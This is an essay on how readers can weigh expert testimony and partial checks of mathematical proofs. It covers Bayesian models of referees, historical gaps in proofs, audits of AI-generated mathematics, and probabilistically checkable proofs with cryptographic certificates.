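Suppose that a proof has a 50% chance of containing a fatal error, and that a referee catches a fatal error 70% of the time and never objects to a sound proof. These figures are assumed, not drawn from data on refereeing. The referee would then approve every sound proof and 30% of those with a fatal error. His approval therefore multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by a Bayes factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 77%.

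If three referees who each miss 30% of fatal errors approve the proof, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3^3, or about 37. This raises the probability from 50% to 97%. Approval from a single referee who reads only half the paper, and so catches 35% of fatal errors, raises it from 50% to just 61%.

Now suppose that 10% of fatal errors lie in a blind spot that all referees share. They might all trust the same faulty lemma, or all skip the computer code. Let b be the share of fatal errors in the blind spot and m the chance that a referee misses a fatal error outside it. The probability that k referees all approve a proof with a fatal error is then b + (1 − b)m^k. Starting from even odds,

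probability that the proof is sound = 1 / (1 + b + (1 − b)m^k)

As k grows, the last term approaches zero and the probability approaches 1/(1 + b), which is just under 91% when b is 10%. In the table, each referee still catches 70% of all fatal errors, and therefore 78% of those outside the blind spot.

| Referees who approve | Independent mistakes | 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
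| 2 | 92% | 87% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 90.9% |

When referees share a blind spot, the fourth and later ones add almost nothing. A reader can do better by choosing a referee who is likely to miss different errors. If a specialist from another field shares only a tenth of the blind spot, the maximum share of fatal errors the referees can catch rises to 99%. This supports Andersen and colleagues' explanation, because the benefit of more experts comes from the differences between them.

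Better prior odds also raise the limit. If the author's record makes the odds 9 to 1 that the proof is correct before anyone reads it, the limit with a 10% blind spot is about 98.9%.

### Kempe's and Hales's proofs

Expert readers can share an author's blind spot, as happened with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, whose flaw went unnoticed for eleven years. Kempe swapped two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions to free a colour for the last region. In one case he made two swaps at once. Each is valid by itself, but the first can alter the chain that the second depends on. William Story, an editor of the journal that published the proof, read it carefully enough to add a note dealing with some special cases Kempe had neglected, but he too missed the error in the double swap.

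The gap in the referees' checking was more obvious for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined about 250 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who worked on it for several years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

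Approval from twelve referees doesn't by itself justify 99% confidence in the proof. Starting from even odds, that confidence would require that all twelve would miss no more than about 1% of fatal errors, and none of them could check all the calculations by hand. If they would all miss 10%, they would have needed prior odds of about 10 to 1 that the proof was correct. Such odds may have been reasonable, since Hales was a respected mathematician and almost everyone already believed the conjecture. But that belief is weaker evidence for this particular proof than for the conjecture itself.

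Hales thought the referees' verdict was not enough, so he started a project to write a complete formal proof, which he and a large team finished in 2014. They corrected errors in the original and closed a gap, but found nothing that invalidated the argument. The referees had been right, although we can't tell from one success whether 99% was a better estimate than 91%.

### The classification of finite simple groups

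The classification of finite simple groups required mathematicians to trust one another on a much larger scale. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing any two in succession gives another member of the collection, and every one can be reversed. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which can't be broken down further. The theorem lists them all: eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American noted in 2015 that some put it closer to 10,000 pages.

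Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. In December 1985 Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* described the 15,000-page proof to a general audience. But the part on quasithin groups was missing. Experts had believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with these groups, but he never finished or published his long manuscript. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades while its proof was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

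This kind of mistake can occur even if every expert is right about his own part. Each can truthfully vouch for the papers he has read while assuming that somebody else has finished the missing one. The experts then call the whole proof complete, although between them they have not checked all of it.

In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell ask who knows the theorem. They argue that any good account of its proof must be essentially social, because describing what each mathematician knows separately will leave something out. Hardwig's second way out, that the community has the knowledge, fits this case well. If so, the knowledge depends on how the community is organised. If the few people who understand one part retire without explaining it, the community will still have the papers but be less able to check them. Partly for this reason,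 several of the original participants started writing a shorter, better organised second-generation proof. Thomas reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* in 2015 that they were partway through.

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete formal proof of the classification, about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Its staff had produced it in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. The work exposed hundreds of problems in the published arguments, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

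The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which uses the structure of certain subgroups to work out what the whole group is. Axiom had based this part on a 1986 paper by John Walter. In one step, Walter claimed that an operation on groups of a certain family always leads to groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), for which the operation leads to a group outside the family. Axiom's team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had both worked on the original classification. The mathematicians devised a new route based on Solomon's 1976 work, and Axiom's system then proved the new theorem it required. 虎嗅网 reports that switching to the second-generation proof would have added many new dependencies.

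Walter's argument failed because of his error, and repairing it took a new theorem. The error was less dangerous to the classification, because experts had other methods available and found a repair quickly. For forty years, then, experts were right that the theorem was true but wrong about one important part of its proof. Using the theorem could not have revealed the error, because a true theorem leads only to true results even if its proof is faulty, whereas applying a false theorem may eventually lead to a contradiction. The test of time that Greiffenhagen's editors valued is therefore mainly a test of whether a theorem is true, and passing it is much weaker evidence that the published proof is valid.

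### Nine mathematicians and an Erdős conjecture

In May 2026 nine mathematicians vouched for a proof that an AI model had produced. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton University later showed that δ can be 0.014. The nine mathematicians published their assessment in a companion paper, which OpenAI had solicited, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

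*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) has nine authors, but their individual comments show that they did not make nine independent checks of the proof. Daniel Litt says OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Thomas Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and the best known of the nine to many readers, says he lacks the background to assess it in detail, so a layperson who gave his name the most weight would be relying on the wrong expert.

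The companion paper is nevertheless much stronger evidence than nine signatures. It contains its own proof, only a few pages long, which simplifies and generalises the original. The model had used several prime numbers to build its point sets, and Sawin saw that one was enough. Experts reading the original could have overlooked a mistake, and a simpler argument for the same result gives readers another reason to believe it. Any number theorist with the right training can also check the short proof herself.

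The case also shows that experts can be wrong about statements that nobody has proved. Most specialists had believed Erdős's conjecture, and Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Readers should therefore distinguish between an expert who says he has checked a proof and one who says a conjecture is probably true. Mathematicians' confidence in the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 was of the second kind.

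By June there was a formal version as well. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one in 14,831 lines of Lean, and another group had independently produced one of about 33,000 lines. Both take as given two theorems about number fields from the 1960s. The team behind the shorter version compared its statements of these theorems with the original sources but did not formalise their proofs. A reader of either version therefore still relies on experts for those two theorems.

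## Checking a sample of steps, compared with an expert's word

A reader who is reluctant to rely on experts can check part of a proof herself. If the number theorist has a proof of 10,000 steps and time to check 100 of them, how much she learns depends on how she chooses those steps and on how many errors the proof contains.

### Random samples

The simplest spot check picks k of a proof's N steps at random and verifies each one. Suppose that a fraction d of the steps is bad and that she never misjudges a step she checks. Each pick has a 1 − d chance of landing on a good step, so

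probability of finding a bad step = 1 − (1 − d)^k

If 5% of the steps are bad, 100 checks find at least one with a probability of 99.4%. The length of the proof doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 checks would work just as well on a proof of 17 million steps. (The formula allows the same step to come up twice, which makes almost no difference when the sample is much smaller than the proof.)

If only one step is bad, she finds it only if it is among the k different steps she picked:

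probability of finding the only bad step = k/N

If a reader checks 100 steps chosen at random from a 10,000-step proof, she has a 1% chance of catching a single bad step. A sound proof always passes and a proof with one bad step passes 99% of the time, so a clean sample has a Bayes factor of 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, in favor of the proof being sound. If she starts at even odds between these two possibilities, her confidence that the proof is sound rises from 50% to 50.25%.

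The table shows how much she can learn by checking 100 steps of a 10,000-step proof, if she initially thinks it equally likely that the proof has no bad steps or the number of bad steps given in the first column.

| Bad steps, if there are any | Chance of finding one | Confidence after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.25% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 73% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

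When there is at most one bad step, a referee who catches 70% of fatal errors does far better, since his approval raises her confidence from 50% to 77%. To match him, she would have to check 7,000 randomly chosen steps without making a mistake, and to reach 99%, about 9,900.

### Why proofs are hard to sample

Sampling works well for estimating how common bad items are. A builder who tests 100 bolts from a batch of 10,000 can tolerate one weak bolt among the untested ones, but a single fatal error in a proof leaves the theorem unproved.

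Honest mistakes are easier to find by sampling when one misunderstanding causes many of them. If it has spoiled 500 steps, 100 random checks will almost certainly hit one of them. But an author who wants to mislead needs only one false step. If a reader checks k steps out of N, the probabilities of her checking each step add up to k, so at least one step has a probability of k/N or less. An author who knows her method can put the error there. Picking at random gives every step a probability of exactly k/N, which is the best guarantee she can have unless the author encodes the proof in a way that spreads any error through the text.

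Checking a sample of steps also can't show that a step is missing. Before 2004, someone could have checked random pages of the published classification of finite simple groups for years without learning that nobody had published the part on quasithin groups.

### Directed checks

Readers who know the subject look where errors are likely. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 steps are difficult, and that any fatal error has a 60% chance of being among them. Checking those 100 steps then has a 60% chance of catching it, compared with 1% for 100 steps picked at random, and finding nothing wrong raises the reader's confidence in the proof from 50% to 71%. The 60% figure assumes an honest author, since one who wanted to mislead readers would hide the error in a routine step.

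Sometimes a referee can use a known obstacle to find the hard step in a proof. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, is zero only on a certain line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has a similar symmetry but also has zeros off the line. An argument that used only the symmetry would also apply to their function, for which the conclusion is false. A referee can therefore look first for the step that uses a property their function lacks, such as the zeta function's expression as a product over the primes. If there is no such step, the referee can reject the proof without finding the exact mistake.

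Special cases and standard counterexamples take little effort to try. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested language models on randomly sampled conjectures, examined how often a conjecture was refuted by an "off-the-shelf" counterexample, meaning one from specialists' standard list of things to try. One counterexample was a graph with a single vertex. Some such counterexamples refute a conjecture only as worded, and the models often suggested amendments that would rescue it.

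*KAPPA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that check statistics papers with Lean. In a paper with one known error, the agents recorded issues with eight of the twelve results they examined. One result failed for functions that are zero near 0. Adding 1 to a random variable gave a counterexample to another result, which needed an extra condition on the values the variable can take.

A reader can test a claim's consequences in the same way. John Walter's 1986 claim about a family of groups implied something about each group in the family, and one group, PSL₂(49), was enough to refute it.

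It can also help to check whether a proof's conclusion answers the original question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit compares OpenAI's claim about the Yang–Mills problem with the official description of the problem by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. The description rules out "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about its properties. Woit says this is what OpenAI's model proved. He objected before the committee of physicists had released the 1,147-page informal proof, so his objection can't have depended on finding a fault in it.

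### Testimony as a report of a partial check

An expert's word is often a report of this kind of directed check. A referee may verify few of the lines in full. He checks the steps he distrusts, tries some examples and reports that he found nothing wrong. A reader who accepts his report benefits from his sense of where errors are likely, but risks relying on someone who was careless or dishonest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he approved the paper without looking. His chance of catching an error then falls from 60% to 54%, and his approval raises the reader's confidence to 68% instead of 71%.

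Repeating a review may add little if the reviewers all overlook the same kind of error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that leading AI models reviewed for twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a system Liu helped develop, then found an error. It uses one agent to propose possible errors and another to test whether they are real.

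### Sampling an author's papers

A reader can also sample whole papers by one author to estimate how often the author's proofs are wrong, though she can't learn this way whether a particular unread proof is right. The first formula still applies, with papers in place of steps. If a fraction d of the papers contain fatal errors, m papers picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − d)^m. This probability falls below 5% once d is larger than about 3/m, so if thirty randomly picked papers are all sound, an error rate above 10% is implausible.

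If she began with no idea of the error rate and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next paper is sound is (m + 1)/(m + 2), or about 97% after thirty sound papers. She can then use 31 to 1 as her prior odds for a paper she hasn't read. This is much more than she could get from checking 100 random steps, though checking thirty papers in full is also much more work.

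On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives the share of main results with Lean code as about 42%. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

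Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it is reasonable to treat them as the work of one author. The exceptions include results on the zeros of the zeta function and on the Hodge conjecture, and checking a sample of the other papers gives little evidence about these.

Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is 0.4%, or 0.8% of the roughly 400 without Lean code. This is a lower limit on the rate of fatal errors, because nobody has checked all the papers. Mowshowitz argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if it weren't.

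The strength of that argument depends on how much reading experts have done. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If experts can't follow a paper, they will probably report no errors in it, whether or not it is sound.

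Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Some mistakes are normal in human work too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers fifty papers from one of the field's leading journals, and seven of them omitted assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the stated theorem is false. For someone who wants to rely on the results, the rate of fatal errors matters more than the rate of mistakes overall. Even if the eleven preprints were a random sample and none of their mistakes was fatal, they would be too few to rule out that one in five such papers has a fatal error.

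A good sample is hard to get. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 families, but chose them because the problems were prominent and did not aim to verify the proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

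*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had released in August and found no surviving confirmed substantive error in a main result. But all ten results had Lean certificates, so we can infer little from them about the 400 October papers without certificates.

Lean code does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, has both a written proof and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

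The papers aren't independent either. The sign error invalidated an argument in one withdrawn paper and a construction that the other two used. Sampling one paper from each chosen family would avoid counting the same success or failure several times, though Xie also looks for results that depend on other manuscripts in the release.

OpenAI's selection of papers could also raise the error rate. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose each family answers one problem, and the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. About 37 of the 372 families would then be wrong, or one in ten. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to also publish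 the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

Researchers can combine checks of suspected errors in proofs with checks of a random sample. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts reviewed all 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in another model's proofs, and confirmed 26. They also reviewed a random 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had not classed as wrong. Reviewing the flagged errors can reveal the judge's false alarms, but only the random sample can reveal errors it missed. The sample was so small that even if all 18 proofs were sound, the error rate among the 371 could be as high as 15%.

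Even a low error rate leaves many wrong papers in a large collection. If the number theorist is right to be 97% confident in each of the 400 papers without Lean code, she should expect about a dozen to be wrong, and she can't tell which ones from the sample.

### Whether argument screens off authority

Once the number theorist has checked part of a proof herself, she must decide how much an expert's approval should still count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, holds that argument "screens off" authority, a term from probability theory. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so the pressure screens off the reading.

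On Yudkowsky's account, true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. Someone who knows the whole argument therefore learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

He adds that this is never exactly true in practice. An expert is more likely to know of any evidence against the claim, and judging a step may take intuitions the reader lacks.

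A reader who checks only part of a proof has not seen the whole argument either. Suppose that she checks her part flawlessly, and that a fatal error, if there is one, lies in that part with probability s. The referee catches 70% of fatal errors wherever they are. A flawed proof then passes her check with probability 1 − s, and both checks with probability 0.3(1 − s). So his approval multiplies her odds that the proof is correct by about 3.3, however much she has checked, as long as s is less than 1. But it raises her confidence by less as she checks more, because there is less doubt left to remove.

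| Chance that her check catches a fatal error | Confidence from her own check | Confidence with the referee's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

Even a reader who has gone through the entire proof can learn from the referee, because she may have missed something. If she has a 20% chance of missing a fatal error, finding none raises her confidence in the proof from 50% to 83%. The referee's approval then raises it to 94%, if his mistakes are independent of hers.

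It also matters which parts each of them checked. Suppose the referee read only half of the proof, and a fatal error is equally likely to be in either half. If she has flawlessly checked the half he read, his approval adds nothing and her confidence stays at 67%. If she has flawlessly checked the other half, his approval raises it to 87%. She should therefore ask him which half he read and spend her own time on the other.

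Readers can rely less on an expert's word when the expert rejects a proof than when the expert accepts it, because confirming an error may require checking only one step, while confirming that a long proof is sound means checking all of it. OpenAI attached a note explaining the gap to each manuscript it withdrew. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit. A reader who can follow the note doesn't need to know who found the error. But ChatGPT, when Lee asked it about the October papers, described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". Unless a verdict like that points to a faulty step, a reader can judge it only by the track record of its source.

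## Proofs encoded so that a few random checks suffice

A reader who checks random steps of a long proof will probably miss a single bad one. She is far more likely to catch it if the author first rewrites the proof in a form that spreads any error over a large part of the text. The simplest way to do this needs only arithmetic on bits.

### From a proof to a list of equations

A program that checks a formal proof carries out a long series of elementary operations on bits, and an equation can describe each one. The arithmetic is ordinary except that 1 + 1 = 0. If an operation's output z is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, its equation is z = xy. If the operation flips x, its equation is z = 1 + x. The last equation sets the program's final output to 1, meaning "accepted". The unknowns are the bits of the proof and all the intermediate results, so the equations have a solution exactly when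 the theorem has a formal proof of the given length.

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) similarly translates the history of a computation into a colouring of a network, so that any error in the history gives two neighbouring points a forbidden pair of colours.

The translation alone does not make errors easier to find. Suppose there are 1,000 equations and the author's values satisfy all but one. A reader who tests one equation at random finds the bad one with probability 1/1,000. She does much better if she tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, adds up the left sides of the included equations, and compares the total with the sum of their right sides. The totals disagree if she included the bad equation, which happens with probability 1/2.

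The probability is still exactly 1/2 if several equations are bad, even though two errors can cancel. Once the coin tosses for every equation except one bad one are fixed, adding that equation to the sum always changes whether the totals agree, so exactly one of the two results of its toss reveals an error. The probability that twenty independent sums all fail to reveal an error is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, however many equations there are.

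A random sum contains about 500 equations and involves most of the unknowns, so she would have to read nearly everything to evaluate it. The author must therefore do the additions in advance, and she needs a way to tell whether he did them honestly.

### The Hadamard construction

The Hadamard encoding of a string of bits lists the sum of every subset of its bits. The string 101 has eight subsets of positions, and its encoding is 01011010. The encoding of 100 is 01001101, so changing one bit of the string changes four of the eight entries. The encodings of any two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their entries, for the same reason that a random sum exposes an error half the time.

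Because the equations contain products such as xy, the author supplies two tables. The first is the Hadamard encoding of his n bits. The second lists the sum of every subset of the n² products of pairs of bits. A single bit x equals x times x, so the second table also covers terms without a product. Once the reader has moved the constants to the right, the left side of any sum of equations is a single entry in the second table.

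The equations xy + z = 0, z = 1 and x + y = 1 have no solution, because the first two force x and y to be 1, which contradicts the third. If an author claims that x = y = z = 1, only the third equation fails. If the reader happens to add the first and third, she gets xy + z + x + y = 1. She looks up the left side in the second table, finds 0, and rejects the claim.

A dishonest author might not compute the tables from any set of values, so the checker also has to test the tables. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised the linearity test, which checks whether a table is close to the encoding of some string. The checker picks two random subsets, R and S, and looks up their entries and the entry for the subset of positions that are in exactly one of them. Positions in both R and S cancel, so in a true encoding the first two entries add up to the third. If a table differs from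 every true encoding in at least 5% of its entries, it fails the test with probability at least 5%.

A table with only a few wrong entries will probably pass, but she can work around those entries. Instead of looking up R directly, she picks a random S, looks up the entries for S and for the combination of R and S, and adds the two entries. Each lookup is at a random place in the table, so if at most 5% of the entries are wrong, she gets the right value at least 90% of the time.

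The consistency test checks that the second table holds the products of the bits in the first. The verifier picks random subsets R and S and multiplies their entries in the first table. By the distributive law, this product must equal the sum of all products of a bit in R with a bit in S, which is an entry in the second table. If the second table encodes anything else, the product and that entry differ with probability at least 1/4. The random-sum test then checks the equations.

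| Test | What it catches | Bits read | Minimum chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, for each table | A table at least 5% away from every true encoding | 3 | 5% |
| Consistency | A second table that doesn't match the first | 4 | 5% |
| Random sum | Values that violate an equation | 2 | 40% |

The last two rows allow for wrong entries that the linearity test has missed. Without such entries, the chances would be at least 25% for the consistency test and exactly 50% for the random sum.

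If the equations have no solution, anything the author writes as a proof must contain at least one of these faults. One round of all the tests reads 12 bits and has at least a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. After 270 rounds, or 3,240 bits, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a million, while a valid proof passes every round.

The soundness error of a randomized check is the largest probability that it accepts a false claim. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) defines it as a bound that holds for every false claim and every string an author could supply, so it doesn't depend on the author's honesty. If the soundness error is one in a million, passing the check has a Bayes factor of at least a million, so a sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the theorem has such a proof ends with at least 1,000 to 1 in favour.

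The tables, however, are too long to write out. A string of 100 bits has 10,000 products, so the second table needs 2^10,000 entries, a number with 3,011 digits. Harsha and Cotter, in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*, explain that constructions of this exponential size are still useful as part of the proof of the full theorem.

### The PCP theorem

Under the full theorem, an encoding of reasonable length can also work. Computer scientists call a proof encoded for such random checks a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This covers formal proofs because a program can efficiently turn the claim "T has a formal proof of at most m symbols" into a network that can be coloured this way exactly when the claim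 is true.

The theorem says that there are a randomized checking procedure V, a constant γ > 0 and a polynomial length limit such that, for every network with n points:

- If the network has a valid colouring, there is a string within the length limit that V accepts with probability 1.
- If it has none, V rejects every such string with a probability of at least γ.
- V runs in time polynomial in n, uses O(log n) random bits and reads O(1) bits of the string.

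O(1) means the number of bits read stays below a fixed limit however large n is, and O(log n) means at most a constant times the logarithm of n. The soundness error is at most 1 − γ for one run and (1 − γ)^k for k independent runs.

The limit on random bits keeps the encoded proof short. A procedure that tosses r coins can choose among at most 2^r sets of places to read. If r is c times the base-2 logarithm of n, there are at most n^c sets, and the encoded proof can leave out any place that isn't in one of them. The Hadamard construction uses about n² coins, which is why its tables are so long.

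Shorter encodings use polynomials instead of subset sums. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so in arithmetic modulo the prime 10,007 they differ at at least 99% of the points. If an author encodes his bits as the values of such a polynomial, changing any bit changes almost the whole table, which is far shorter than a table of subset sums.

To test whether a table holds the values of such a polynomial in several variables, the reader picks a random line through the space of points. The author must have supplied a one-variable polynomial for each line, and the reader checks that the polynomial for her line matches the table at a random point on it. The entries are now numbers instead of bits, but each takes only about log log n bits to write, which is short enough for the author to encode with a relative of the Hadamard code.

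The polynomials for the lines were too long for this treatment. Earlier proofs got around this by nesting one PCP inside another, which made them hard to teach. Amireddy and colleagues found a more economical encoding for the polynomials, and their descriptions of the checking procedure and of the honest author's work take about a page each. In October 2026, eleven weeks after posting the proof, they fixed an error in one lemma and changed the tests accordingly.

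### How the theorem developed

Work on PCPs grew out of interactive proofs, in which a reader questions an author who may be lying. O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem* describes a burst of results that researchers emailed one another between November 1989 and January 1990. The last, by László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund, showed that a reader who can question several authors separately can efficiently check claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long.

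In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy applied these methods to proofs of ordinary length. They had in mind theorems such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no single person had checked. They showed that an author can turn any formal proof into a "transparent" one that a reader can check in time polynomial in the logarithm of its length. They remark that this logarithm is always small, since even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. They also kept the transparent proof almost as short as the original, because squaring the length of the classification, from 15,000 pages to 225 million, seemed too much.

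Later in 1991 Uriel Feige and four colleagues used such proofs outside theorem checking, to show that for some optimization problems a good approximate answer is as hard to find as an exact one. If a claim is true, an author can write a PCP that passes all the reader's tests, but any attempted proof of a false claim must fail a sizeable share of them. A program that could even roughly estimate the largest share of tests that any proof can pass would therefore reveal whether the claim was true. O'Donnell credits this discovery with setting off the intense research of the next two years.

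Early in 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra reduced the number of random bits to O(log n) and the number of bits read to less than log n. Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy then reduced the bits read to a constant, which completed the proof of the theorem. Nobody calculated the constant, but it was rumoured to be about a million. The New York Times reported the result that April under the headline "New Short Cut Found for Long Math Proofs".

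In 1997 Johan Håstad reduced the number of bits the reader has to check to three. She adds three bits of the encoded proof and compares the sum with the expected value. She accepts a false claim with a probability only slightly above 1/2. Because she also has a small chance of rejecting a valid proof, she has to count failures over many runs instead of rejecting at the first one.

Irit Dinur found a very different proof in 2005. She started from a list of constraints, each linking two unknowns, where as few as one might fail. Her transformation at least doubles the share of constraints that fail, up to a fixed limit, and lengthens the list by only a constant factor. If one constraint in a million fails, repeating the transformation about twenty times is enough to raise the share to that limit.

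Researchers also kept shortening the encoded proof. According to *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024), Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman brought its length close to n in 1994, and Dinur's method gives n times a power of log n. Spielman's *Computationally Efficient Error-Correcting Codes and Holographic Proofs* (1995) combined an encoding only slightly longer than the original with a check that reads a constant number of bits and runs in polylogarithmic time. When a check reads two symbols, Dinur's method alone cannot reduce the soundness error below 1/2. The 2024 paper makes this error as small as desired at near-linear length, but each symbol then comes from a large alphabet.

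### What the reader must still trust

The soundness error measures only the risk that the reader's random checks miss an error in the proof. She also needs to know that she is checking the right statement. A correct proof of a slightly different theorem passes every test, and if the statement is too long to read in full, she could miss a small change in it. Babai and colleagues therefore required the proof's author to put the statement into an error-correcting code, which makes such a change visible. They expected fully formal statements to be very long, since these include all the definitions and axioms they rely on.

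The equations must also describe the proof checker correctly. If the program that generates them leaves one out, a false claim may pass every time. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault that lets any false claim through. Then passing has a Bayes factor of at most 100, however many rounds she runs, which can take her from even odds to about 99% confidence. Shared blind spots limit the value of extra referees in the same way.

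The author must not be able to predict the checker's random choices. If he knows which 3,240 bits she will read, he can make those bits fit together and fill the rest with nonsense. He must also fix the whole string before she chooses, or he could invent each answer after seeing the question. Babai and colleagues considered saving space by using a program that computes entries on request, but warned that it could adapt its answers to pass the check. They proposed questioning one copy of the program, repeating a randomly chosen question to a separate copy, and rejecting if the answers differ.

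Repeated attempts raise the chance that a flawed proof passes. If an author submits a million flawed proofs to a test with a soundness error of one in a million, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 63%. A reader who expects this can do 540 rounds instead of 270, which reduces the error for each attempt to one in a trillion and the risk across all million attempts to about one in a million.

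A complete formal proof must exist before anyone can encode it. The equations describe how a program runs on that proof, so the author needs every step, including those that a published proof leaves to the reader. The method reduces the reader's work but adds to the author's. It could not have helped the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, because no formal version existed at the time.

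### Certificates that rely on cryptography

Even an encoded proof of near-linear length may be too long to send. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how the author can keep the string and send only a short hash of it, followed by the parts the reader asks to check. The author uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short output, typically 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. The author hashes each block of the string, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. He sends this hash to the reader, who replies with the places she wants to see. He returns those blocks with the other hashes she needs to recompute the final one. If the string has a trillion blocks, she needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, for each place.

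The final hash commits the author to the string before he sees the questions. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali showed how to remove the exchange between author and checker. The author uses the hash to compute which places to open, so any change to the string also changes the places. Anyone can then check the resulting file, and Micali concluded that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness.

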